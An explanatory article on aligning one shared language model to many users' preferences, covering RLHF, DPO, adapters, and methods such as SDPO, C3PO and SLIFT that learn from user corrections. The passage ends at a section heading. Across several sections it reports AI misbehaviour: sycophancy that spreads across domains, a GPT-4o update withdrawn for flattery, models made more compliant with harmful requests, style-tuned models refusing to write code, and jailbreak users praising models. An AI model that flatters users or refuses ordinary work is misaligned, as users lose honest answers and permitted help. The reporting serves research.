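# Aligning one language model to several users' preferences without making it worse for others

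## One model, many users

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Companies such as OpenAI serve one model to many people, who want different things from it. Some want a short answer, while others want every step of the reasoning. Aligning a model means training it further until it responds the way people want. This is harder with several users because all their requests use the same weights, which are the numbers stored in the model. A developer who adjusts the weights to please one user also changes the model for everyone else.

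### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one, so most preference training starts from comparisons. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, the team trained the language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

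Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden score *r*, and the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

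The reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who is judging. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors, all of whom had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness and some from lasting differences of taste, but the scores of a reward model of this form cannot separate the two. As the team acknowledged, the training therefore fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

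A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what people judged. A language model that trains hard against it can drift into strange responses that score well, or collapse into giving one high-scoring answer over and over. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before the update, the *reference model*, and charge the updated model for moving away from it. If *policy* means the language model seen as a rule that gives each response a probability, the training goal is to make this as large as possible:

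average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known result that the best possible policy for this goal takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β), and rescales so that the total is one. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and their scores are one point apart, the best policy gives the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) still describes RLHF with a KL penalty as "a widely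 used template".

The KL penalty limits how much the model changes overall but does little to control where it changes. It averages over the training prompts, so a large shift on a few rare prompts that matter to one user barely increases it. InstructGPT was trained with a KL penalty and still did worse than plain GPT-3 on some reading-comprehension tests and at translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

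*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the scores in terms of that policy. Each score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term takes a great deal of computation, but it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. A developer can compute the rest from the two models' probabilities. Each training step raises the probability of the response that a person chose and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, though according to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), this depends on an implicit assumption.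 In their standard forms, both methods learn from pooled comparisons that don't identify who made them, and both store the result in weights that all users share.

### Why an update for one person reaches everyone

Training moves in small steps. For each example the software computes a gradient, the direction in which to nudge every weight so that the wanted response becomes more probable. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, work out what one such step does to any other response. To a first approximation, the change in that response's log probability is

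step size × (gradient of the other response · gradient of the training example)

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when two directions agree, negative when they oppose each other, and zero only when they are at right angles. Other behaviour stays put, then, only where the gradients happen to be perpendicular. Nothing in the expression marks off a topic, or the person who asked for the change.

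*Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) considers a model that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral. A user wants it to learn that religion carries no sentiment, so that "I'm Muslim" comes out neutral, and adds many neutral sentences with religious words to the training data. The model then labels "I love Islam" neutral as well. Ren and colleagues' analysis suggests why. Part of the inner product multiplies how far two examples push the output in the same direction by how similar the two inputs are inside the network. The new examples push "neutral" up and "positive" down, but the right label for "I love Islam" is positive. That sentence also shares its subject, and presumably much of its internal representation, with the new examples. Because the inputs are similar and the outputs are opposed, the product is negative, and training on the new examples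 lowers the model's confidence in the right label.

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways such damage occurs. In a *collision*, one or a few updates conflict sharply with something the model already does. In *erosion*, many weak conflicts accumulate over the course of training, and no single example causes the damage.

Experiments on larger behaviours show the same leakage. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered one trait at a time in three models, by prompting or by training, and measured the others in a set of 24. Over 237 runs, the untargeted traits shifted on average about a quarter as much as the targeted one. One odd side effect was that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The team ran each combination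 only once, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single pairing. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes an older and stranger case from work by Betley and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on outdated names for birds led a model to behave more broadly as though it belonged to the 19th century.

A developer can keep one user's update from affecting other users by storing it separately from the model's main weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows how to freeze those weights and train a small *adapter* beside them. For each weight matrix W, the method adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA and only B and A change during training. The developer can then load a different adapter for each user. Hu, Shen and colleagues estimate that storing 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes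 for 100 full copies.

Giving each user a private adapter protects other people but does little to keep a change on its topic. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one field, then asked them about others. Models that had learned flattery on legal questions flattered at nearly the same rate when giving financial and sports advice. For unsafe answers, the carry-over was weaker but regular, and using an adapter instead of training all the weights barely changed it. These experiments deliberately instilled bad habits in models of at most 14 billion parameters, which is quite different from a user politely correcting a model. Still, a developer who trains a single adapter on everybody's feedback, or merges an adapter into the main weights, should expect changes to spread as they do in ordinary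 fine-tuning. Another drawback of private adapters is that most individuals give too little feedback to learn much from, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*.

### Interference and literal disagreement

If the user who cares about "I love Islam" complains and both users look at both sentences, they will probably agree that the first is neutral and the second positive. Neither user wanted the outcome that the model produced. Khani and Ribeiro built their method, CoAlign, around this case, which they call *interference*. Training for one person's request changed the model's behaviour on inputs that the request was not about.

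Now suppose another user thinks "I'm Muslim" is itself a positive statement, because people mostly write it with pride. This is a *literal disagreement*, meaning that two users want different responses to the same input. The two situations look alike after an update, because in each, someone reports that the model has got worse. Asking both users to label the same sentence distinguishes the two situations.

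More data can fix interference, but the examples have to fall where the two requests overlap. If someone adds "I love Islam" with the label "positive", along with similar sentences, the model can no longer rely on the shortcut that religious words mean "neutral". Khani and Ribeiro warn that pooling two users' data is not enough. They imagine a world in which only bananas are yellow, so a model can recognise bananas by colour alone until a second user introduces corn. The clash is useful because it exposes a rule that was wrong from the beginning, but the model still needs examples that separate bananas from corn.

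More examples cannot settle a literal disagreement. With a thousand more labels for "I'm Muslim", the developer could learn how many people favor each label, but the model would still have to return only one. Khani and Ribeiro set this problem aside by assuming that every input has a single true answer. Their method can reveal a disagreement, but they leave its resolution to discussion, a vote, or a model that reflects several perspectives.

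The developer has to either choose between users or treat them differently. Xie and colleagues formalize the second option as a reward that depends on the user as well as the prompt and response, the two inputs Bradley-Terry training normally uses. A beginner and an expert who type the same question may well want different answers, and a model with information about who is asking can answer them differently. This works for explanations and tone, but less well when the output has to be the same for everyone, as when a company uses one sentiment scoring system for all its reviews.

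### Three standards for a good update

Whether an update is an improvement depends on how one adds up its effects on different people.

An update meets the *higher average* standard if users' total gains exceed their total losses, however large the losses to some of them. It meets the *better worst case* standard if it improves the model for the users served worst. Users who are better off can all lose, as long as nobody ends up below the old minimum. A training goal that raises the worst-served group's welfare as far as possible is called a *max-min objective*. The third standard is that *nobody is worse off* than under the current model, beyond a stated tolerance, and developers can impose it as a *no-regression constraint*. An update can meet this standard even if all the gains go to the users the model already served best.

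When the problem is interference, a good enough repair can meet all three standards, because some model labels both sentences correctly. When users literally disagree, the standards can conflict. If the current model takes one side on "I'm Muslim", the third standard forbids switching to the other side, however many people would welcome it, so the users whose view the model adopted first keep the advantage. Khani and Ribeiro in effect use two of the standards. Their stated goal is the lowest average error over all users' requests, while their procedure makes each new user check that nobody else's request has broken.

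The second and third standards also require someone to specify which groups count. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall figure of 50%, so an evaluation based only on the total would give it a perfect score.

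### From a message to a release

A preference usually starts as feedback from a user, who might tell the chatbot that "I'm Muslim" was not a complaint, or press the thumbs-down button. The developer first has to turn this feedback into a *training signal*, and a thumbs-down doesn't show what the user would have liked instead. The developer then has to decide the *scope* of the correction, meaning the users, tasks and contexts it should apply to. The correction about "I'm Muslim" might apply only to that sentence, to statements of religion generally, or to any statement of identity, and it might apply only to this user or to all users.

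The developer then has to combine the correction with everyone else's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did this for ChatGPT at the time. Reinforcement learning used many reward signals with different weights, including whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. Staff tested many small changes separately and then merged them into a single model. They checked that model with automatic tests on fixed sets of questions, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, and a trial with a small share of users, in which the company looked at aggregate measures such as thumbs-up rates and usage. A test that would catch the fault in "I love Islam" belongs at this stage, but the developer may not have thought to write one.

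On release, the new weights replace the old ones for all users of that model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after launch because it flattered people too much. Fully restoring the earlier version took around 24 hours. The rollback also applied to everyone, including the trial users who had liked the new version.

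## Turning what users say in conversation into a training signal

InstructGPT learned from contractors whose job was to rank answers, but users of a deployed chatbot mostly reveal their preferences while trying to finish a task. They can reveal them through clicks, corrections, stated rules, examples, or answers to the model's questions.

### What each kind of feedback reveals and costs

The easiest way for users to give feedback is to click. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally show two responses and ask which is better. But clicks don't show the user's reason. Someone who picks the shorter of two responses may like brevity, or may have spotted a mistake in the longer one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, so both can be wrong. Training on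 clicks also teaches the model people's biases, such as a liking for long answers and flattery.

A user who corrects the model in their next message only has to write a sentence, which they would probably have written anyway to get a usable answer. They can say what was wrong and sometimes how to fix it. The developer has the harder task of telling corrections apart from new requests and guessing whether the user would want the same thing next time.

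A stated rule, such as "when coding, include type hints", partly answers that question because it specifies when it applies. But the user has to notice the preference and put it into words. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They recruited 16 people on Twitter, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting, and asked each to choose four email-writing tasks. For two of the tasks, the participants supplied two example emails each. They also wrote and revised prompts for GPT-4. Finally, they compared emails for the other two tasks without knowing which method had produced each one.

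Emails generated from the participants' own prompts won 46.9% of their comparisons, while GPT-4 with no guidance won 27.3%, so writing instructions clearly helped. Pasting the example emails into the prompt worked slightly better, at 51.6%, but each method took part in only about 128 comparisons, so the difference is six wins.

An example can convey things that are hard to put into a rule, such as tone, but writing one takes the most work. Shaikh and colleagues' participants often rewrote nearly half of GPT-4's draft when preparing their examples. Their method, DITTO, makes better use of a few examples by assuming that the user's text is better than anything the model would write. It generates several responses to the same prompt, pairs them with the user's example, trains on the pairs with DPO, and repeats the process with the updated model. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, was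 trained with DITTO on four emails per person and wrote emails that won 68.8% of their comparisons. One of the researchers also chose between 500 pairs of responses, but training on those choices worked less well than DITTO with four examples.

After learning someone's writing style through DITTO, models often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Storing the new style in an adapter and switching the adapter off for other tasks fixed this.

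GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer work suggests that much of the difficulty comes from preferences people don't state. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) includes a test in which a model has to summarize a text to suit a user whose preferences it doesn't know. Success rates often approached 100% when the user volunteered comments on the draft, but were far lower when the user waited for the model to ask questions, which the paper describes as the more realistic case.

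Recognizing a lasting preference is also difficult for software. *Promptile* (2026) examined 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users. Not all the prompts contained a preference worth reusing, and identifying those that did required reading the surrounding conversation. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to extract preferences from chats as rules. The model found 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of the rules it extracted were correct.

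A model can instead ask users about their preferences. An answer may reveal a preference the user would never have thought to mention, though only on the subject of the question. But questions interrupt the user, and people differ in how many they will put up with. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likable models are, includes some invented users who enjoy two or three quick questions and others who accept one at most. A model therefore needs to know something about a user before it can decide whether to ask.

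### What people write after a bad answer

Corrections are the most plentiful written feedback, and much of the research on them uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Many of these conversations are nearly identical. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) removed near-duplicates from the 478,498 English conversations in its copy, which left 384,336.

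Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. *WildReward* (2026) classes 17% of follow-up messages as negative feedback and 82% as neutral. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that 26.5% of all user messages, or about 36% of follow-ups, refined or corrected an earlier request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them.

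Part of the spread must come from different definitions of feedback. Liu and colleagues, for example, count a request for missing information as negative feedback. Automatic labeling adds uncertainty. Even with an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had marked by hand in WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS.

Praise makes up only about 1% of messages in WildChat, and it can be a poor training signal. Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that led to praise in LMSYS were attempts to get around a model's safety training, and the users were encouraging the model to go on. *WildReward* describes the reverse case, in which a model correctly refuses a request and the user complains. A developer who simply trained toward praise and away from complaints would make the model more compliant in both cases.

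Users disagree even when their feedback is sincere. Jin and colleagues used a language model to summarize the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their chat histories. About 50% preferred long, informative responses, and 36% preferred concise ones. Sixty percent wanted expert-level answers, while 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow.

### Learning from the next message

A model can often correct itself within a conversation after a user complains. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) from User Interactions, that trains the model to respond from the start as it would have after the complaint. Distillation usually trains one model to match another's output probabilities, but in SDPO the same model supplies both sets of probabilities.

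Each training example is a triple (*x*, *y*, *o*), where *x* is the conversation up to and including the latest request, *y* is the model's response, and *o* is the user's next message. In one of the team's examples, the user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet (*x*). The model responds, "YES, water is wet." (*y*), and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." (*o*). A long conversation yields several triples, one for each follow-up.

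The software then runs the same model on *x* again, but adds *o* to the prompt and labels it as a future message that should guide the answer. The resulting probabilities are called the *hindsight distribution*, written π(· | *x*, *o*), where π is the policy. The model doesn't write a new response at this stage. Instead, the software goes through the old response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and compares its probability with and without the complaint. The *advantage* of token *y*ᵢ is

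*A*ᵢ = log [π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎)]

where *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for all the tokens before it. A token has a positive advantage if the complaint makes it more probable, and a negative one if the complaint makes it less probable.

Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 60% originally and 6% with the complaint in the prompt. Its advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so training will make the comma less probable. The user asked for the word "YES", so its probability should fall little or not at all. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole sentence.

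The training loss extends this comparison to every token that could have come next at each position:

*L* = Σᵢ KL(π(· | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π̄(· | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎))

The bar over the second π means that training treats the hindsight distribution as a fixed target and moves only the ordinary policy toward it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that updating only on the tokens in the response, weighted by their advantages, gives the same gradient on average, and they use this simpler version in their experiments. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that, with logged conversations, SDPO doesn't need newly generated responses, pairs of better and worse responses, or a reward model.

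SDPO uses KL divergence to pull the policy toward the corrected behavior, whereas RLHF uses it to keep the policy near the reference model. The SDPO loss has no separate term that limits how far the model drifts or protects its responses to other users.

SDPO has some protection against irrelevant messages. In one example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks for 27 × 4. The arithmetic question barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the advantages are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. When the user instead follows up by asking for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative advantages. But Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO cannot by itself distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to push the model toward unsafe behavior. They suggest that a developer could add principles to the hindsight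 prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback.

They also offer a theoretical argument that SDPO serves the user. It assumes that users tend to send the follow-ups they find most rewarding, and that the model takes account of a follow-up exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The expected advantage of a whole response is then

*r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*)

where *r* is the user's hidden reward and *Z* is a normalizing term. The team calls these assumptions idealized, and the formula has another weakness. Unlike the leftover term in DPO, *Z* depends on the response, so it doesn't cancel when two responses are compared. If a response would make every possible follow-up equally rewarding, *r* equals log *Z* and the advantage is zero, however happy the user is. Maximizing the advantage is therefore not the same as maximizing the user's reward, even under the idealized assumptions.

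### Effects on general ability

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. About 6,000 of them had no follow-up message, and the other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 triples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the original responses, so the models in the experiment learned from complaints about other models' mistakes. The training therefore only approximates the method described above, in which a model learns from reactions to its own responses.

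The team also trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The table gives the scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | Qwen3-8B, unfiltered WildChat | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, adjusted for length) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
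| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (math and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

With WildFeedback, the 8B model improved on every benchmark, but by less than three points on each. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard prompts, more than a tenth of its original score. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that smaller models are less able to use the follow-up. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained less than two points on any benchmark.

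Training on unfiltered conversations gave the 8B model about half as large a gain on AlpacaEval and left it slightly worse than before on hard prompts. The team gives no margins of error for these scores, so the smallest differences may be noise. Ordinary fine-tuning had a clearer effect, as training Qwen3-4B to imitate the responses in WildFeedback lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Since those responses were poor examples, the gains from SDPO must have come from what users wrote back.

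These benchmarks measure general ability, so they are mainly relevant to the higher-average standard. They don't measure whether the update suited the people whose complaints it used or made the model worse for people who want the opposite. If one person asks for shorter answers and another for longer ones, SDPO adds both corrections to the same weights.

### Adapting to simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether SDPO can adapt a model to one person's preferences. A language model played the user by following a written profile, and the same model judged the results.

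In the first test, the simulated user wanted summaries that were concise, casual and easy for beginners. The judge preferred the updated Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200. The updated model matched and sometimes beat a copy of the original that had the user's full profile in its prompt. In the DITTO study, people had to write the prompts themselves. This test suggests that even when a prompt fully describes what the user wants, a small model may follow it less well than what it has learned in training.

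In another run, the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model soon switched to the new style. In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions for each, and kept to the earlier ones while it learned the later ones. The profiles for this kind of test describe users who dislike emojis, filler praise, and long, heavily formatted answers.

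Real users are much harder to learn from. The simulated users were instructed to comment briefly and only on the preferences in their profile, so nearly every follow-up contained relevant feedback. The judge was told to ignore factual accuracy, so a model that became more casual and less accurate could still have scored well. Tests with real people are feasible, even on a fairly large scale. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated models in an earlier study. Each of them chatted with four models side by side, including one fine-tuned on that person's own ratings.

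The three preferences in the longer test were also compatible. A response can leave out emojis, praise and heavy formatting at once, so the result doesn't show that one set of weights can serve people who want opposite things. The reversal test comes closer to such a conflict, and the new preference replaced the old one. If the new preference had come from a second person using the same weights, the first person would have lost the style they had taught the model.

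### Other ways to use the same message

Jin and colleagues have the model rewrite its answer in response to a user's complaint, then use DPO to train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. If the user complains "I said YES or NO only", the rewrite would presumably be "YES". Each training pair also includes a written summary of the user's long-term preferences, so the model can learn that different people want different rewrites.

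In a test of this, OpenAI's o3 model compared Llama-3.1-8B's responses to messages from 100 WildChat users with ChatGPT's original responses, taking the users' earlier conversations into account. Llama won 32.5% of the time before training and 54.9% after training, with the summary in its prompt. A version trained on rewrites made without the user's complaint won 47.3% of the time with the same kind of summary, so the complaint itself was useful. Ten people preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, though they were judging on behalf of the users who had written the messages.

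Most of this gain depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor prompts and rewrites that scored lower than the original response. Without the filter, training improved the result by 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Filtering may also discard feedback from some of the users the method is meant to serve. The team counts feedback that doesn't fit common expectations as noisy data, and a user with unusual tastes could easily give such feedback. As one safeguard, the reward model takes the user's summary into account when it scores a rewrite.

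Liu and colleagues had less success with rewrites. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained two 7B models to imitate the results. Using the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. For instance, Mistral 7B scored 31.8 on WildBench after training on WildChat rewrites that used the complaint, and 51.7 after training on those that did not.

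A follow-up often adds a wish that the original request didn't contain, which may explain the damage. If someone asks for a recipe and then for metric units, the model may learn to convert units for people who never asked. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes can make it follow explicit instructions less closely. Their study did not use Jin and colleagues' filter or user summaries, and it trained models to imitate the rewrites without contrasting them with the rejected responses. Any of these differences could explain the weaker results. Liu and colleagues do not settle whose preferences a model should follow when users disagree.

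Hao and colleagues take much less from each message, which their system converts into a number between −1 and 1. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" lower the number, "thanks" raises it, and a change of topic moves it closer to zero. This discards nearly everything the user wrote, and a sarcastic "thanks" would presumably count as praise. However, the system uses the number only to adjust a small record of that user's preferences and leaves the language model's weights fixed, so a misread message affects only that user.

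## Keeping one user's correction from spreading too far

Someone asks a chatbot to draft an email, gets four paragraphs, and replies, "Be briefer." They may mean this email, all their emails, or everything the model writes for them. If the developer trains the model on that reply without finding out which they meant, the model may start giving everyone shorter answers, including a student who wanted every step of a proof. Researchers call this *overgeneralization*, meaning that the model applies feedback in situations it wasn't meant for.

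### Teaching a rule along with its limits

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) presents C3PO, an early method for applying a rule only to relevant tasks. The developer starts with one written rule, such as "answer specific Python questions with only code." GPT-4 then writes prompts to which the rule applies, such as a request for a basic queue in Python. It also writes *near-scope* prompts, which look related but shouldn't trigger the rule, such as a question about good C++ libraries. Unrelated prompts, such as a question about the Haitian revolution, come from an existing collection.

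For each prompt within the rule's scope, the model writes an answer and then revises it to follow the rule. This gives DPO a rejected response and a preferred one. For all the other prompts, the model's original answer serves as the text to imitate. The training loss is

*L* = *L*(DPO, in scope) + λ₁ *L*(imitation, unrelated) + λ₂ *L*(imitation, near scope)

The first term teaches the rule, and the other two hold behavior steady elsewhere, with λ₁ and λ₂ setting how firmly.

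Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on 100 rules, half written by them and half by GPT-4, and trained a separate Mistral 7B adapter for each rule. The first score in the table measures how much better the model followed the rule where it applied. Zero means no better than before, and one means much better. The second score measures how much the model's behavior changed, in either direction, where the rule did not apply, so lower is better.

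| Method | Following the rule where it applies | Change where it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Rule in the prompt, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Imitating the revised answers, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
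| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The model followed a rule most closely when the rule was in its prompt, but it also applied the rule to many unrelated questions. Asking the model to consider first whether the rule applied halved this spread but also reduced compliance considerably. C3PO kept most of the compliance with less than a third of the spread. Plain DPO did worse than C3PO on both measures. DPO uses a reference model, but its loss here included only prompts where the rule applied, so nothing in the loss directly constrained the model's answers to other prompts.

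These figures probably overstate somewhat how well C3PO works. GPT-4 wrote most of the prompts and scored the results for all but 14 of the rules, and the test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts. Stephan and colleagues also designed every rule to apply only in some contexts, whereas feedback like "be briefer" gives GPT-4 little information about where it applies. Even when a rule is clear, C3PO learns only which prompts the rule covers, so if one user wants bare code in answer to Python questions, everyone who uses the updated weights gets bare code.

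### Sorting a message before training on it

SLIFT, the method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, starts from ordinary follow-up messages, in which users rarely state a rule. A language model splits each message into separate points, compares each point with the user's original request, and assigns it one of three labels.

Let *V*(*x*) be the set of responses that fully satisfy the request *x*, and let *V*(*x*; *c*) be the members of that set that also have property *c*, the thing the user is now asking for. A part of a message is a *Fix* if

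*V*(*x*; *c*) = *V*(*x*)

In that case, every valid response already has the property, so a response without it was wrong or incomplete. The part is a *Spec* if *V*(*x*; *c*) contains some but not all of the valid responses, which means the user is choosing among answers that would all have been acceptable. Anything else is a *Null*, including vague reactions, demands that contradict the request, and new tasks.

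In the paper's worked example, a user corrects a fact and holds the model to a length limit (both Fixes), suggests an analogy with a kitchen (a Spec), and asks for an unrelated poem (a Null). By definition, the length limit is a Fix only if it followed from the original request. Under the labeling instructions, a user's later demand is not evidence that the task required it, so "Be briefer", said about an email with no stated length, should be labeled a Spec.

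When Qwen3-8B labeled messages from WildFB, a collection of real feedback drawn from WildChat, it marked only 19% of their parts as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. SDPO, which SLIFT builds on, puts the whole message into the hindsight prompt, so it can turn any of these parts into default behavior.

The labels are imperfect. A second language model reviewed 500 WildFB parts that SLIFT had labeled as Fixes and agreed with 84% of those labels. It classed another 9% as Specs, so some individual preferences still end up in the lessons meant for everyone.

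### Default behavior and optional edits

SLIFT trains two adapters on the same frozen model. The *Generalist* learns from the Fixes and writes the first draft of every answer. Its training goes through an old response token by token, as SDPO does, and minimizes the average of

KL(*p*ᴳ ‖ *p*ᴴ) + λ KL(*p*ᴳ ‖ *p*ᴮ)

*p*ᴳ is the Generalist's probabilities for the next token, given only the request. The hindsight probabilities *p*ᴴ come from the original model with the Fixes added to its prompt, and *p*ᴮ comes from the original model without any feedback. The second term is an *anchor*, which penalizes the Generalist for moving away from the original model's predictions. SLIFT sets λ to 0.5.

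The best compromise between the two terms at each position is proportional to (*p*ᴴ)^(2/3) × (*p*ᴮ)^(1/3). In the earlier YES-or-NO example, the complaint cut the comma's probability from 60% to 6%. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the Generalist's best value is about 15%, so the anchor reduces the correction but leaves most of it in place.

The *Specialist* handles the Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's draft, then outputs KEEP or APPLY. With APPLY, it adds a short list of changes, and the Generalist revises the draft once to make them. To create the training examples, the original model reads the Specs that users wrote and works out the right output for each draft. It is instructed to include a change only if something in the request or the draft makes it relevant. The Specialist has to predict the output from the request and the draft alone, without access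 to those Specs.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The models in the MemoryBench row learned from the feedback of users simulated by a language model. The models in the other rows learned from 15,000 real WildFB conversations.

| Test | Before | SDPO | Generalist only | Full SLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBench, new tasks | 49.2 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 55.9 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 82.6 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
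| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 44.5 | 41.8 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.3 | 60.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Wins over the logged answer, WildFB | 77.4 | 75.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |

SLIFT improved the model on everything except knowledge, which hardly changed. A second model, Ministral3-14B, showed the same pattern. Real conversations produced smaller gains than simulated ones, and differences in feedback quality may explain part of the gap. By another model's assessment, the feedback was relevant, specific and usable in 97% of the simulated tasks, compared with 50% of the real ones.

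SDPO lowered every score in the four WildFB rows, but Kleine Buening and colleagues, who developed SDPO, had reported small gains for the same model. They trained on a different selection of WildChat conversations, and a rival team produced the WildFB results, so these conflicting results don't establish how well SDPO works.

The researchers also removed parts of SLIFT one at a time. The variant most relevant to overgeneralization trained the Generalist on Fixes and Specs together. With Qwen3-8B, this variant scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the untrained model, while discarding the Specs gave 47.0. Turning people's optional wishes into default behavior thus erased nearly all of the model's gain on general requests. The contrast is less clear elsewhere, since the two variants scored about the same with Ministral3-14B, and on MemoryBench the combined training did slightly better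 than discarding the Specs.

KEEP examples teach the Specialist to leave a draft alone when it needs no edits. Removing them from its training lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 86.4 to 72.2, ten points below where it had started, probably because unneeded edits made drafts violate instructions they had already followed.

### Whose preference the Specialist applies

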